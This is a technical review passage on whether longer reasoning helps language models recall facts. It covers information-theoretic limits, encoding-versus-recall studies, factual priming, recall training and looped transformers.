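Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the flat accuracy. It starts with an *arbitrary fact*, one that neither the question nor other facts help to infer. A stranger's birthday is close to an arbitrary fact. Formally, each question has m possible answers, the true answer A is equally likely to be any of them, and the answers to different questions are independent.

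They then define thinking broadly, as any procedure that queries a trained model with fixed parameters any number of times and then turns the whole transcript T into a final answer R. Each query may depend on the question and on everything the model has written so far. The definition covers a long chain of thought, repeated sampling with a vote, and any mixture of the two, but not search or other outside sources.

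Under this definition the truth can influence the final answer only by way of the parameters:

A → parameters → T → R.

Training may have left some trace of A in the parameters. From then on, the parameters and the question fix the probability of everything the model writes. If training left no trace of whether someone was born on the 3rd or the 17th, the model will produce the same thoughts with the same probabilities in either case. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to every chain of this kind. Let I(A; X) be the *mutual information* between A and X, which is the number of bits that X reveals about A. Then

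I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; parameters).

A further result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ (I(A; parameters) + 1) / log₂ m.

The number of queries does not appear in the formula, so more thinking cannot raise the limit.

Suppose a model has retained the month and year of a person's birth but not the day. About 30 dates remain, and nothing in its parameters makes one more likely than another. However long the model thinks, it has about a 3% chance of picking the right one.

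This 3% comes from counting the dates directly. Fano's inequality gives a much looser limit on accuracy. For the 30 remaining dates, about which the model has no information, the limit is 1/log₂ 30, or 20%. For all 73,000 or so dates in two centuries, it is 76%, because the model has about 11 of the 16 bits needed to identify a date. The second limit is high because the formula uses only the average amount of information. A model with an average of 11 bits per person might instead have stored about 70% of the birth dates in full and nothing about the rest, and it would then score about 70%. The number of questions a model can answer therefore depends on how its stored information is spread over the facts, as well as on the total amount.

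The example also shows why more attempts mean more errors. If the model has stored only the month and year for 1,000 people, and it answers for 100 of them and declines the rest, it will get about 3 right and 97 wrong. If longer thinking leads it to answer for 600, it will get about 20 right and 580 wrong. Its accuracy over all 1,000 questions rises from 0.3% to 2%, though it has gained no knowledge. Zhao and colleagues base the claim that longer thinking makes a model answer more often on their experiments, since the theorem does not predict it, and they leave the cause to later work.

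Few real questions are entirely arbitrary. A name can suggest a nationality, and some answers are more common than others, so a guess often does better than chance. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the limit on accuracy is higher.

### What the ceiling leaves open

The theorem limits accuracy by what the parameters contain, but it doesn't show that a short answer uses all of that information. Suppose a model has stored that someone was born on Easter Sunday in 1931, but not the date. That is enough to work out that the date was 5 April, so the ceiling is 100%. But finding the date of Easter takes a series of small calculations, and a model that answers at once may well get it wrong. If the model has room to work through them, it can get the date right without any new information.

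Zhao and colleagues allow for such cases. They call a question *compute-limited* if the model has the information but has not made full use of it, and *information-limited* if the information is missing or too weak. But a flat accuracy curve looks the same whether the model lacks the information or is using its extra time badly. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20% to 41% when it was allowed to think at all, so its immediate answers had used only part of the information it held. Its parameters may also hold answers to some of the remaining 59% of questions. The study does not estimate how much information any of the models has about the answers, so the theorem is a plausible explanation of the flat curves but cannot be used to predict where a curve should flatten.

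Some evidence suggests that models use the extra time badly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. The curves may therefore be flat partly because training concentrated on mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning for recall could bring a model closer to the limit set by its stored knowledge, but could not raise that limit unless it also taught the model new facts. Search can raise the limit because each result may contain information the model has not stored.

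### Newer models

The pattern for wrong answers mostly held in 2026 results, but several newer models gained more accuracy than the Singapore study would suggest. The table uses early-2026 results from *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test by the testing company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Wrong answers are recalculated as a share of all questions.

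| Model | Effort levels compared | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low to high | 37% to 41% | 47% to 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium to high | 22% to 24% | 33% to 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium to extra high | 38% to 44% | 38% to 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high | 14% to 16% | 74% to 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | low to high | 16% to 22% | 66% to 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low to high | 47% to 56% | 45% to 40% |

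The results include eleven models at two or more effort levels, excluding settings with little or no thinking. Ten of them gave more wrong answers at the highest level than at the lowest. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro, also gained the most accuracy. Some models gained six to nine points, well outside the margin of error for 6,000 questions, so longer thinking helped them produce facts. That is compatible with the theorem if the facts were already in their parameters. Some of the gain may also come from lucky guesses, since most of the models declined fewer questions at higher effort.

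Longer thinking still helps less with factual knowledge than with reasoning. *GIM* (2026) tested recent models at several thinking levels on tasks that combine different abilities, and placed the results on a common scale of ability. Going from medium to high effort raised scores by 0.26 on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but by only about 0.12 on world knowledge. On such a scale, a gain of 0.12 would typically raise a model's score on a set of questions from 50% to 53%, and a gain of 0.26 would raise it to 56%. Because the tasks mix abilities, part of the gain on knowledge may come from reasoning.

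Extra thinking now adds very little at the highest settings. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5 answered 56% of the Omniscience questions correctly at high effort and 57% at extra high. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its harder edition from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest.

The newest models differ far more in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 at extra high effort and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort, so long thinking does not always lead to a guess. However, a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge. In another 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*,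 MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it has only about a billion parameters and ran without thinking.

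## Facts that a model holds but reaches only by thinking

GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when it could think before answering, but longer thinking added almost nothing. Apart from lucky guesses, the extra right answers must already have been in its parameters. Two Google Research studies from early 2026 measured how many facts models store but fail to produce, and examined how thinking helps models recall some of them.

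### Testing storage and recall separately

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but could not produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by testing for *encoding*, whether a fact is in the parameters, and *recall*, whether the model can produce it when asked. Both tests use only questions and the model's answers, because outsiders cannot inspect the parameters of most leading models.

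The encoding test recreates the setting in which a model probably learned the fact. Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money lists three founders who came from another band, Friends Again, and then names the bassist who joined them. The researchers gave the model the article up to the bassist's name and asked it to continue. In a second version, they ended the same text with a question about the name. They counted the fact as encoded if the model got either version right in more than half of eight attempts. They turned thinking off so that the model had little chance to work out the answer from other facts.

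The recall test left out the article. Two differently worded questions asked for the bassist, and two more asked the reverse, which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got all four right in more than half of its attempts. Each model took the test both with thinking off and with thinking on.

An automated pipeline drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, discarding any that seemed guessable or had more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues then tested 13 models on ten questions per fact, four of them multiple-choice. Eight attempts at each question in each mode produced over 4 million answers. The results place each fact in one of five *knowledge profiles*. The table defines the profiles and gives the percentage of facts in each for four models. Two of these are the largest and smallest models the study tested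 from Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
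| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Stored but not recalled

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 could not recall 34%. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. It helped with at most a fifth of the facts that a model had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps models recall stored answers and seldom helps them work out new ones. The recovery figures somewhat overstate the net benefit of thinking, because they leave out facts that a model knew without thinking but lost when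 thinking was on.

Larger models stored more facts but did not recall all of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model in the study, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Calderon and colleagues compared the most-read and least-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts from popular pages but only 63% of those from obscure pages. Thinking raised recall by 11 percentage points for popular pages and 20 for obscure ones.

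Thinking also helped more with reversed questions. A model trained on "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A, a weakness called the *reversal curse*. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking added 12 points in the original order and 19 in the reversed order, which nearly closed the gap.

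Multiple-choice questions were no harder in reversed order, and nine of the models did better that way. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and have trouble only in producing the answer. But a model can also recall the bassist of each band on the list and compare that name with the one in the question, which only needs the link in the order it learned.

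Part of the gap between encoding and recall arises because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it answers all four recall questions correctly. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though all the questions were equally hard. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5's 83% on questions in the article's order is a fairer comparison, but the model still could not directly recall about one in six encoded facts.

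### Whether Wikipedia facts flatter the encoding figure

The encoding figure of 95–98% may be high because all the facts come from Wikipedia. Developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training text, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies showed how much storage depends on repetition. Even an obscure Wikipedia page may appear in training text more often than a parish newsletter or a product manual. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because models were likely to have trained on it, and they caution that their findings may not hold for other text.

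Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and kept those on which sources disagree. For example, Mother Teresa's date of birth appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. They tested 32 models without search on 1,094 questions about these facts. The three best models gave neither documented answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2–3% of questions. They gave both documented answers about half the time.

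A failure rate of 2–3% does not show that the best models store nearly everything outside Wikipedia too. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources, including Wikipedia, supported both answers, so the facts were not found only on the discarded pages. A question with two acceptable answers is also easier to get right, and when a model gave only one, the test could not show whether it had stored the other.

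The results by subject give some support to the worry about Wikipedia. Averaged over the models, the share of questions with both answers was 39% for people, organisations and events, and 6% for consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated training on Wikipedia may be part of the reason. Scores on Li's questions about minor museums and little-cited researchers kept rising with model size, which also makes it unlikely that current models have stored nearly all facts. The 95–98% figure probably applies only to facts that developers train on heavily. Running the encoding test on another collection of documents would check this directly, and the pipeline could probably do it.

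### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Thinking helps models recall facts such as the year someone entered a hall of fame, even though this, unlike a calculation, has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters, and therefore the same stored knowledge, in both modes.

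The questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covers facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse. Each model answered every question 100 times with thinking and 100 times without, and the researchers compared pass@k between the two modes. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, a model without thinking should catch up as it draws more samples. None did within 100 attempts, and the gap often widened. With Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

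A high pass@k can also come from varied guessing, since 100 different guesses at a year will probably include the right one. Two results suggest that guessing is not the main explanation. Thinking also helped on EntityQuestions, where the answers were names with very many possibilities. Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to think gave the right answer in a larger share of attempts with thinking on. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, though these models differ in other ways too.

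Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms by which thinking helps a model recall facts, and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation, which helps regardless of what the thinking text contains. They replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, a single answer was right 20.6% of the time with no thinking and 26.2% of the time with this filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come merely from switching the model into its thinking mode.

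The filler helps because the model processes every repeated word through all its layers and can draw on the question each time. This gives it more internal results to use when it picks the answer. But the words are fixed in advance, so the model cannot write down an intermediate result and build on it, as it can in a real chain of thought.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew unevenly up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Ordinary thinking scored about 28% for a single answer on nearly the same questions, so filler accounted for most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. But no length of filler matched ordinary thinking on a measure that gives more weight to large numbers of attempts.

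The other mechanism is recalling related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues call *factual priming*. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra.

To test whether the listed facts themselves helped, the researchers extracted them from each chain of thought. They removed any that repeated the question or gave away either the right answer or the answer the model had chosen. Then they switched thinking off and gave the model the question and the remaining facts. It did much better than with filler of the same length, and the list recovered most of the gain in pass@k from thinking. In the Nepal example, the model named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler. On EntityQuestions, replacing the model's thinking with the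 list worked as well as full thinking and used far less text.

It can be hard to remove an answer from such a list without leaving a hint. As a check, the researchers deleted every statement that mentioned the right answer or the model's own answer, even in another context. The remaining list helped less, but still clearly more than the filler.

Factual priming may also help explain why models did so well on the encoding test, where they read about 100 words of related facts before they had to supply the missing one. On the recall test, they had to produce such facts themselves, and they could write them down only when thinking was on.

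### When the related facts are invented

A model that writes its own hints can get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact they had extracted from the chains of thought. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all the facts were correct and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

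Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. So the researchers also compared chains of thought containing false facts with chains containing only correct ones for the same question, using questions with at least ten chains of each kind. They plotted the accuracy of the first kind against that of the second and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, so an association remained, but a much weaker one than the overall figures suggest.

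Even that may overstate the effect, because some of the accuracy rates came from only ten chains, and noise from such small samples flattens a fitted line. The comparison also doesn't show that a false fact caused the wrong answer, because an attempt that starts by mistaking one person for another could produce both.

Always taking the model's answer from a chain of thought that contains facts, all of them correct, would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This would be impractical for closed-book questions, because checking the facts requires search, and a system with search could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using such checks during training, to reward models for correct intermediate facts.

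### Training models to recall

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* gives evidence that reasoning models could recall more than they do by default. When the researchers added "think step-by-step" to questions for four reasoning models, accuracy on factual questions rose by 0.8 points on average. On mathematics, where the models already reasoned well without being told to, three of the four got slightly worse.

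They then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60% to 70%. The improvement partly carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where accuracy rose from 31% to 35%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

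With training, the model's thinking on trivia questions grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it did not look better reasoned. Often the trained model just reached the right name sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and ended with an Abdul Hamid, while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling.

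Training can improve recall even when a model answers without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions directly, rewarding correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training, so the models could not improve just by learning the tested answers. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms across four sets of questions. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30% to 46%. Voting among 32 answers from the model before this training helped only slightly. Prompting it to reason step by step helped more, but less than the training and less consistently.

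The training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they already gave occasionally. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts by a trained model were about as good as 16 or 32 by the original, but the gap was much smaller at 256 attempts. Of the questions the original model got wrong, the training fixed about half of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in 128 samples. It also fixed 6–13% of those where the right answer had never appeared, so a model may have stored an answer even if it doesn't appear in 128 samples.

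Accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed. The models started at around 4–5%, and a method that rewards right answers provides little training signal when a model produces almost none. The models are small, and many of the answers may be missing from their parameters.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that better training could let a model recall directly some of the facts it now reaches only by thinking. The training happens once, whereas thinking uses computation on every query.

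### Deductions from stored facts

Thinking is more clearly needed when the answer follows from stored facts but never appeared in the training text. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents containing two sets of invented facts about categories with made-up names. If all members of one category belonged to a second, and members of the second had some property, the model should be able to deduce that members of the first had it too. The researchers gave the model a few examples of useful thinking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions about the first set of facts only.

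On deductions that combined two facts, the model did nearly as well from memory as it did with all the documents in its prompt. It did about equally well on a second set of facts, which it had not been trained to think about. Adding written-out deductions to the training text instead helped only with the first set, which those deductions covered. Storing the facts and deriving conclusions when needed therefore worked even where nobody had trained the model to think about the facts or written out the deductions in advance.

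Reversals were much harder when the model had no other way to find the answer. In one test, Chaudhry and colleagues taught the model descriptions of fictional celebrities, always giving the name first, and then asked for the name that matched a description. The model failed without thinking, even with 16 attempts, but with thinking it sometimes succeeded by going through the people it remembered and checking each from name to description, the direction it had learned. When asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and rejected each in turn.

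The method was unreliable. The model first had to generate the right name, which the researchers made easier by training it to list names from the set at random, and it sometimes checked a name wrongly. The search also takes longer as the number of candidates grows. A model can go through 120 celebrities, but going through everyone in its training data would take far too long unless something narrowed the search. Storing the fact in both directions makes the search unnecessary.

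These results seem to conflict with GPT-5's success on reversed Wikipedia questions. The results probably differ because real facts often appear in both orders somewhere in the training text, while the test celebrities appeared in only one. By thinking, a model can find a reverse link it stored weakly, but if the training text contained no such link, it has to search for the answer.

### Why some thinking helps and more soon does not

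The Google studies compared no thinking with some thinking, while the study of fourteen models mostly compared some thinking with more. Zhao and colleagues note that thinking can help compared with none, but that the gains level off as thinking gets longer. Small amounts can be enough: an average of fewer than 100 tokens of thinking per question raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 60%. The Gemini 2.5 models stopped improving on SimpleQA at a budget of about 1,024 tokens, and filler stopped helping Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 2,048.

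The gains are also consistent with the information ceiling. The text "Let me think." contains no facts about the question, so any right answer it helps the model produce, apart from a lucky guess, must depend on information already stored in the parameters.

It is less certain why the gains stop so early. The model may recall the most useful related facts first, so that later ones add little and are more likely to be invented. This would fit what Zhao and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-20b, which spent most of its long chains of thought supporting a wrong answer it had reached early. But the decline with long filler needs another explanation, since filler contains no invented facts. Very long repetition may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

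Gains from longer thinking also level off at different points in different models. Some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, still improve at high effort.

Even with thinking on, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the Wikipedia facts despite having encoded them. Neither Google study tracked recall of these facts as real thinking grew longer, so it is unclear how many a larger reasoning budget could recover. Training for better recall may be more promising, given how much Yang and colleagues gained without any thinking.

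## Models that run the same layers several times

A model that thinks longer does more computation, but it also writes more text, which can contain recalled facts that help with the next step. A *looped model*, or model with recurrent depth, adds computation without adding text by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Because the number of parameters stays fixed, looped models offer an unusually clean test of whether extra computation can replace stored knowledge.

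### How looping works

An ordinary model with 24 layers runs each layer once for every token it writes. A looped model feeds the output of layer 24 back into layer 1 and runs the whole stack again. After four loops it has done 96 layers' worth of computation but still stores only 24 layers. Each loop takes about the same amount of computation, in both training and use.

Zhu and colleagues built two open models of this kind, called Ouro, and trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Training began with eight loops per token but became unstable, so the researchers reduced the number to four.

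Easy tokens may not need all four loops. After each loop, a small added component called the *exit gate* uses the internal state to calculate the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. The software tracks the total probability that the model would have stopped so far, and ends the looping when this reaches a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The total is 0.2 after one loop, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84 after three. The model therefore stops after two loops with a threshold of 0.5, and after three with a threshold of 0.8.

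Such a gate can easily learn never to stop early. Later loops usually predict better, so training shifts the gate towards them. Those loops then receive more of the training signal and improve further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the gate for spreading its probability over all the loops. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop noticeably improved the prediction. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% with all four.

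To see what looping does, researchers compare a looped model with two ordinary ones. The first uses the same layers only once. It has the same number of parameters as the looped model, so any difference comes from the extra computation. The second has a separate layer for every step. It does the same amount of computation with more parameters, so the comparison shows what the looped model loses by storing less.

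### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, using models of 1 to 40 million parameters. They generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, showed the models each biography 1,000 times, and ran the layers once or four times. Models with and without looping both stored about 2 bits per parameter, and looping gave no advantage as the models grew.

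These looped models did not pack facts more densely into their parameters, although information theory allows it. A parameter typically takes up 16 bits of computer memory, but training stores only about two bits of facts in it. A looped model might have stored more facts in each parameter and unpacked them over several passes.

Looping helped a great deal when tasks required combining stored knowledge. In one test, the models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions such as (a × b) + (c − d), keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and give the answer immediately. The table shows accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

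| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, used six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, used once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, used twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

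A random guess would be right 4% of the time, so two layers used once had learned almost nothing about the hardest expressions. Two layers used six times did more than twice as well as twelve separate layers.

The twelve-layer model could do everything the two looped layers do if training gave each pair of its layers the same parameters. Its low score on the hardest expressions is therefore a result of training, not of a limit on what the model could represent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing layers greatly reduces the number of possible solutions training has to search. This should help when a task repeats one operation many times, as nested arithmetic does. Each figure is the best of three training runs, so typical results may be lower.

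The other test was closer to ordinary knowledge. Zhu and colleagues invented 500 people, connected them at random by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor", and asked questions that required following three links in a row. The model had to name the last person without writing down the people in between. The researchers trained six-layer models on between 2.5% and 25% of the 800,000 possible questions. Models that ran their layers two or four times needed fewer training examples to answer new questions correctly than models that ran them once. Running the six layers four times also worked better than using 24 separate layers, though the researchers caution that they may not have tuned the 24-layer model well enough.

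Neither test required much storage. Addition, subtraction and multiplication with remainders up to 22 have fewer than 1,600 results to remember, which is about 7,000 bits. The relations between the 500 people come to less than 70,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger amount would fit into 35,000 parameters, and the six-layer models had tens of millions. The tests therefore measure how well a model learns to combine facts when it has ample room to store them, and cannot show whether looping would help a model that had run out of room.

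Zhu and colleagues also proved that a simplified looped model can follow long chains of facts in few loops. Suppose the model's internal state holds, for each person, a list of the people found so far by following links from that person. In each loop, the model extends each list with the lists of the people already on it, so the distance covered doubles. A chain of 16 links then takes five loops. The links can come from a mix of the model's parameters and the prompt. The proof assumes an internal state that grows with the number of people, and other features that Ouro lacks, so it shows only one way looping could help.

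Experiments on trained models partly fit this account. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes two of them. Kohli and colleagues found that longer chains need more loops, and that this number rises in steps. Fu and colleagues found that a model's internal state can contain the right intermediate person in a form that the next loop is not set up to use.

### Ouro on standard tests

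The full-size Ouro models did well for their number of parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 79% on GSM8K, against 73% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the two were level on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On MMLU, which requires more factual knowledge, Ouro scored 67% and Qwen3 scored 73%. These comparisons are not controlled, because the two models were trained on different text and Qwen3 was trained on nearly five times as much.

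Running the models for more loops than they had in training did not help. The smaller model's MMLU score rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, then fell to 64% with eight. A version of the larger model is trained to write a chain of thought and uses the loops for every token. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, this version scored 76% with four loops and 39% with eight. On the 2024 AIME problems, it did best with three. An operator can therefore save computation by stopping early, but cannot keep adding loops the way one can extend a reasoning budget.

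Zhu and colleagues compared MMLU scores by subject to see what the extra loops improved. Between one loop and four, accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic. It rose only from 36% to 39% on the "global facts" questions and from 44% to 50% in virology. They conclude that loops help mainly with reasoning.

The full list of subjects fits this pattern less well. Accuracy rose from 39% to 80% in high-school government and politics, which requires many memorised facts, but only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra. The model learned to use four loops, so after only one it may hold many facts that it cannot yet produce. If so, the large gains in some factual subjects would come from extra computation helping the model recall facts it had already stored, as a little thinking did in the previous section.

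### Memorisation and reasoning at equal perplexity

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues at Google, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison on ordinary text. The researchers trained models on 250 billion tokens and compared looped versions with a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters. All the looped versions ran 24 layers' worth of computation. The table gives average accuracy for models with 12 layers' worth of parameters and for the full 24-layer model. In the "middle loop" version, the first four and last four layers run once and the middle four run four times.

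| Tasks | 12 layers, once | 12 layers, twice | Middle loop | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Questions about a given passage | 26.9% | 30.8% | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7% | 34.3% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 35.7% | 51.2% | 56.5% | 47.5% |

The simple reasoning tasks need no outside knowledge. For example, the model reads a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b and has to give the value of d. Running the 12 layers twice beat 24 separate layers on these tasks and on word problems, but on closed-book questions it closed only about a third of the gap between running the 12 layers once and using 24 separate layers. A model with four layers run six times scored 57% on the reasoning tasks, well above the 24-layer model, but 6.7% on closed-book questions.

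However, the looped models were also worse at predicting text in general, which makes their scores on particular tasks hard to interpret. Saunshi and colleagues therefore compared models at equal *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better. They tested each model repeatedly during training, plotted its accuracy on each group of tasks against its perplexity at the time, and fitted a line. For closed-book questions, the lines nearly coincided, meaning that a looped model recalled about as many facts as an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. At equal perplexity, looped models were more accurate than ordinary ones on word problems and questions about a passage, and much more accurate on the simple reasoning tasks.

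Saunshi and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards reasoning, meaning that looping makes training more likely to produce a model that reasons well. Part of the effect may come from matching the models on perplexity. Predicting text well takes both facts and reasoning, so a model with less room for facts can reach the same perplexity only by being better at something else. That would not explain why looped models sometimes beat the 24-layer model outright.

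The middle-loop version complicates the contrast between reasoning and memorisation, because it had half the parameters of the 24-layer model but almost the same score on closed-book questions. This is consistent with a fixed capacity of 2 bits per parameter if neither model was close to that limit. That is plausible, because ordinary text repeats most facts far less often than the biography experiments did, and both models got about 89% of the questions wrong. The middle-loop version may then have made up for having fewer parameters by using what it had learned better.

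A model can also gain some of the benefit of looping while keeping separate layers. Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between successive blocks of four layers, so that the blocks became nearly alike. Its perplexity hardly changed, but its score rose from 29% to 36% on word problems and from 47% to 57% on the reasoning tasks. Closed-book accuracy rose slightly, from 11.2% to 12.5%. The improvement in reasoning seems to come from training a model to repeat similar operations, since it occurred without reducing the number of parameters.

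### The same training budget without loops

Matching a larger model with fewer parameters helps when memory is scarce, but looping takes a lot of computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that training the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro with four loops takes about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to use it for loops, more parameters or more text.

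Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much repeating layers helps in 116 training runs. All their models ran 20 layers' worth of computation per token, but some were looped, meaning that they used a middle block of layers two, four or eight times. They fitted a scaling law in which a block used r times counts as r^φ separate blocks, so φ = 1 would mean that repeating a block is as good as adding new ones, and φ = 0 that repetition adds nothing. They found φ = 0.46, which makes a block used four times worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters then predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

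Schwethelm and colleagues found that ordinary models did best on closed-book questions at every training budget, and that their lead over looped models generally grew with the number of loops. On word problems and simple reasoning tasks, they found no reliable difference. These results are less favourable to looping than those of Saunshi and colleagues, although the tasks were largely the same. The models in most of these runs were much smaller or trained on far less text, so they may have been too weak to show a difference in reasoning. In a longer run on 47 billion tokens, the looped model was again furthest behind on factual questions and about level on the reasoning tasks.

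φ also depends on the model's design and the kind of task. Giving the loops a better way to pass information to one another raised it to 0.65. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted φ to closed-book questions alone, they got 0.58, and for questions about a given passage they got 0.71. Sharing layers therefore seems to have harmed recall more than reading comprehension, although the margins of error overlap.

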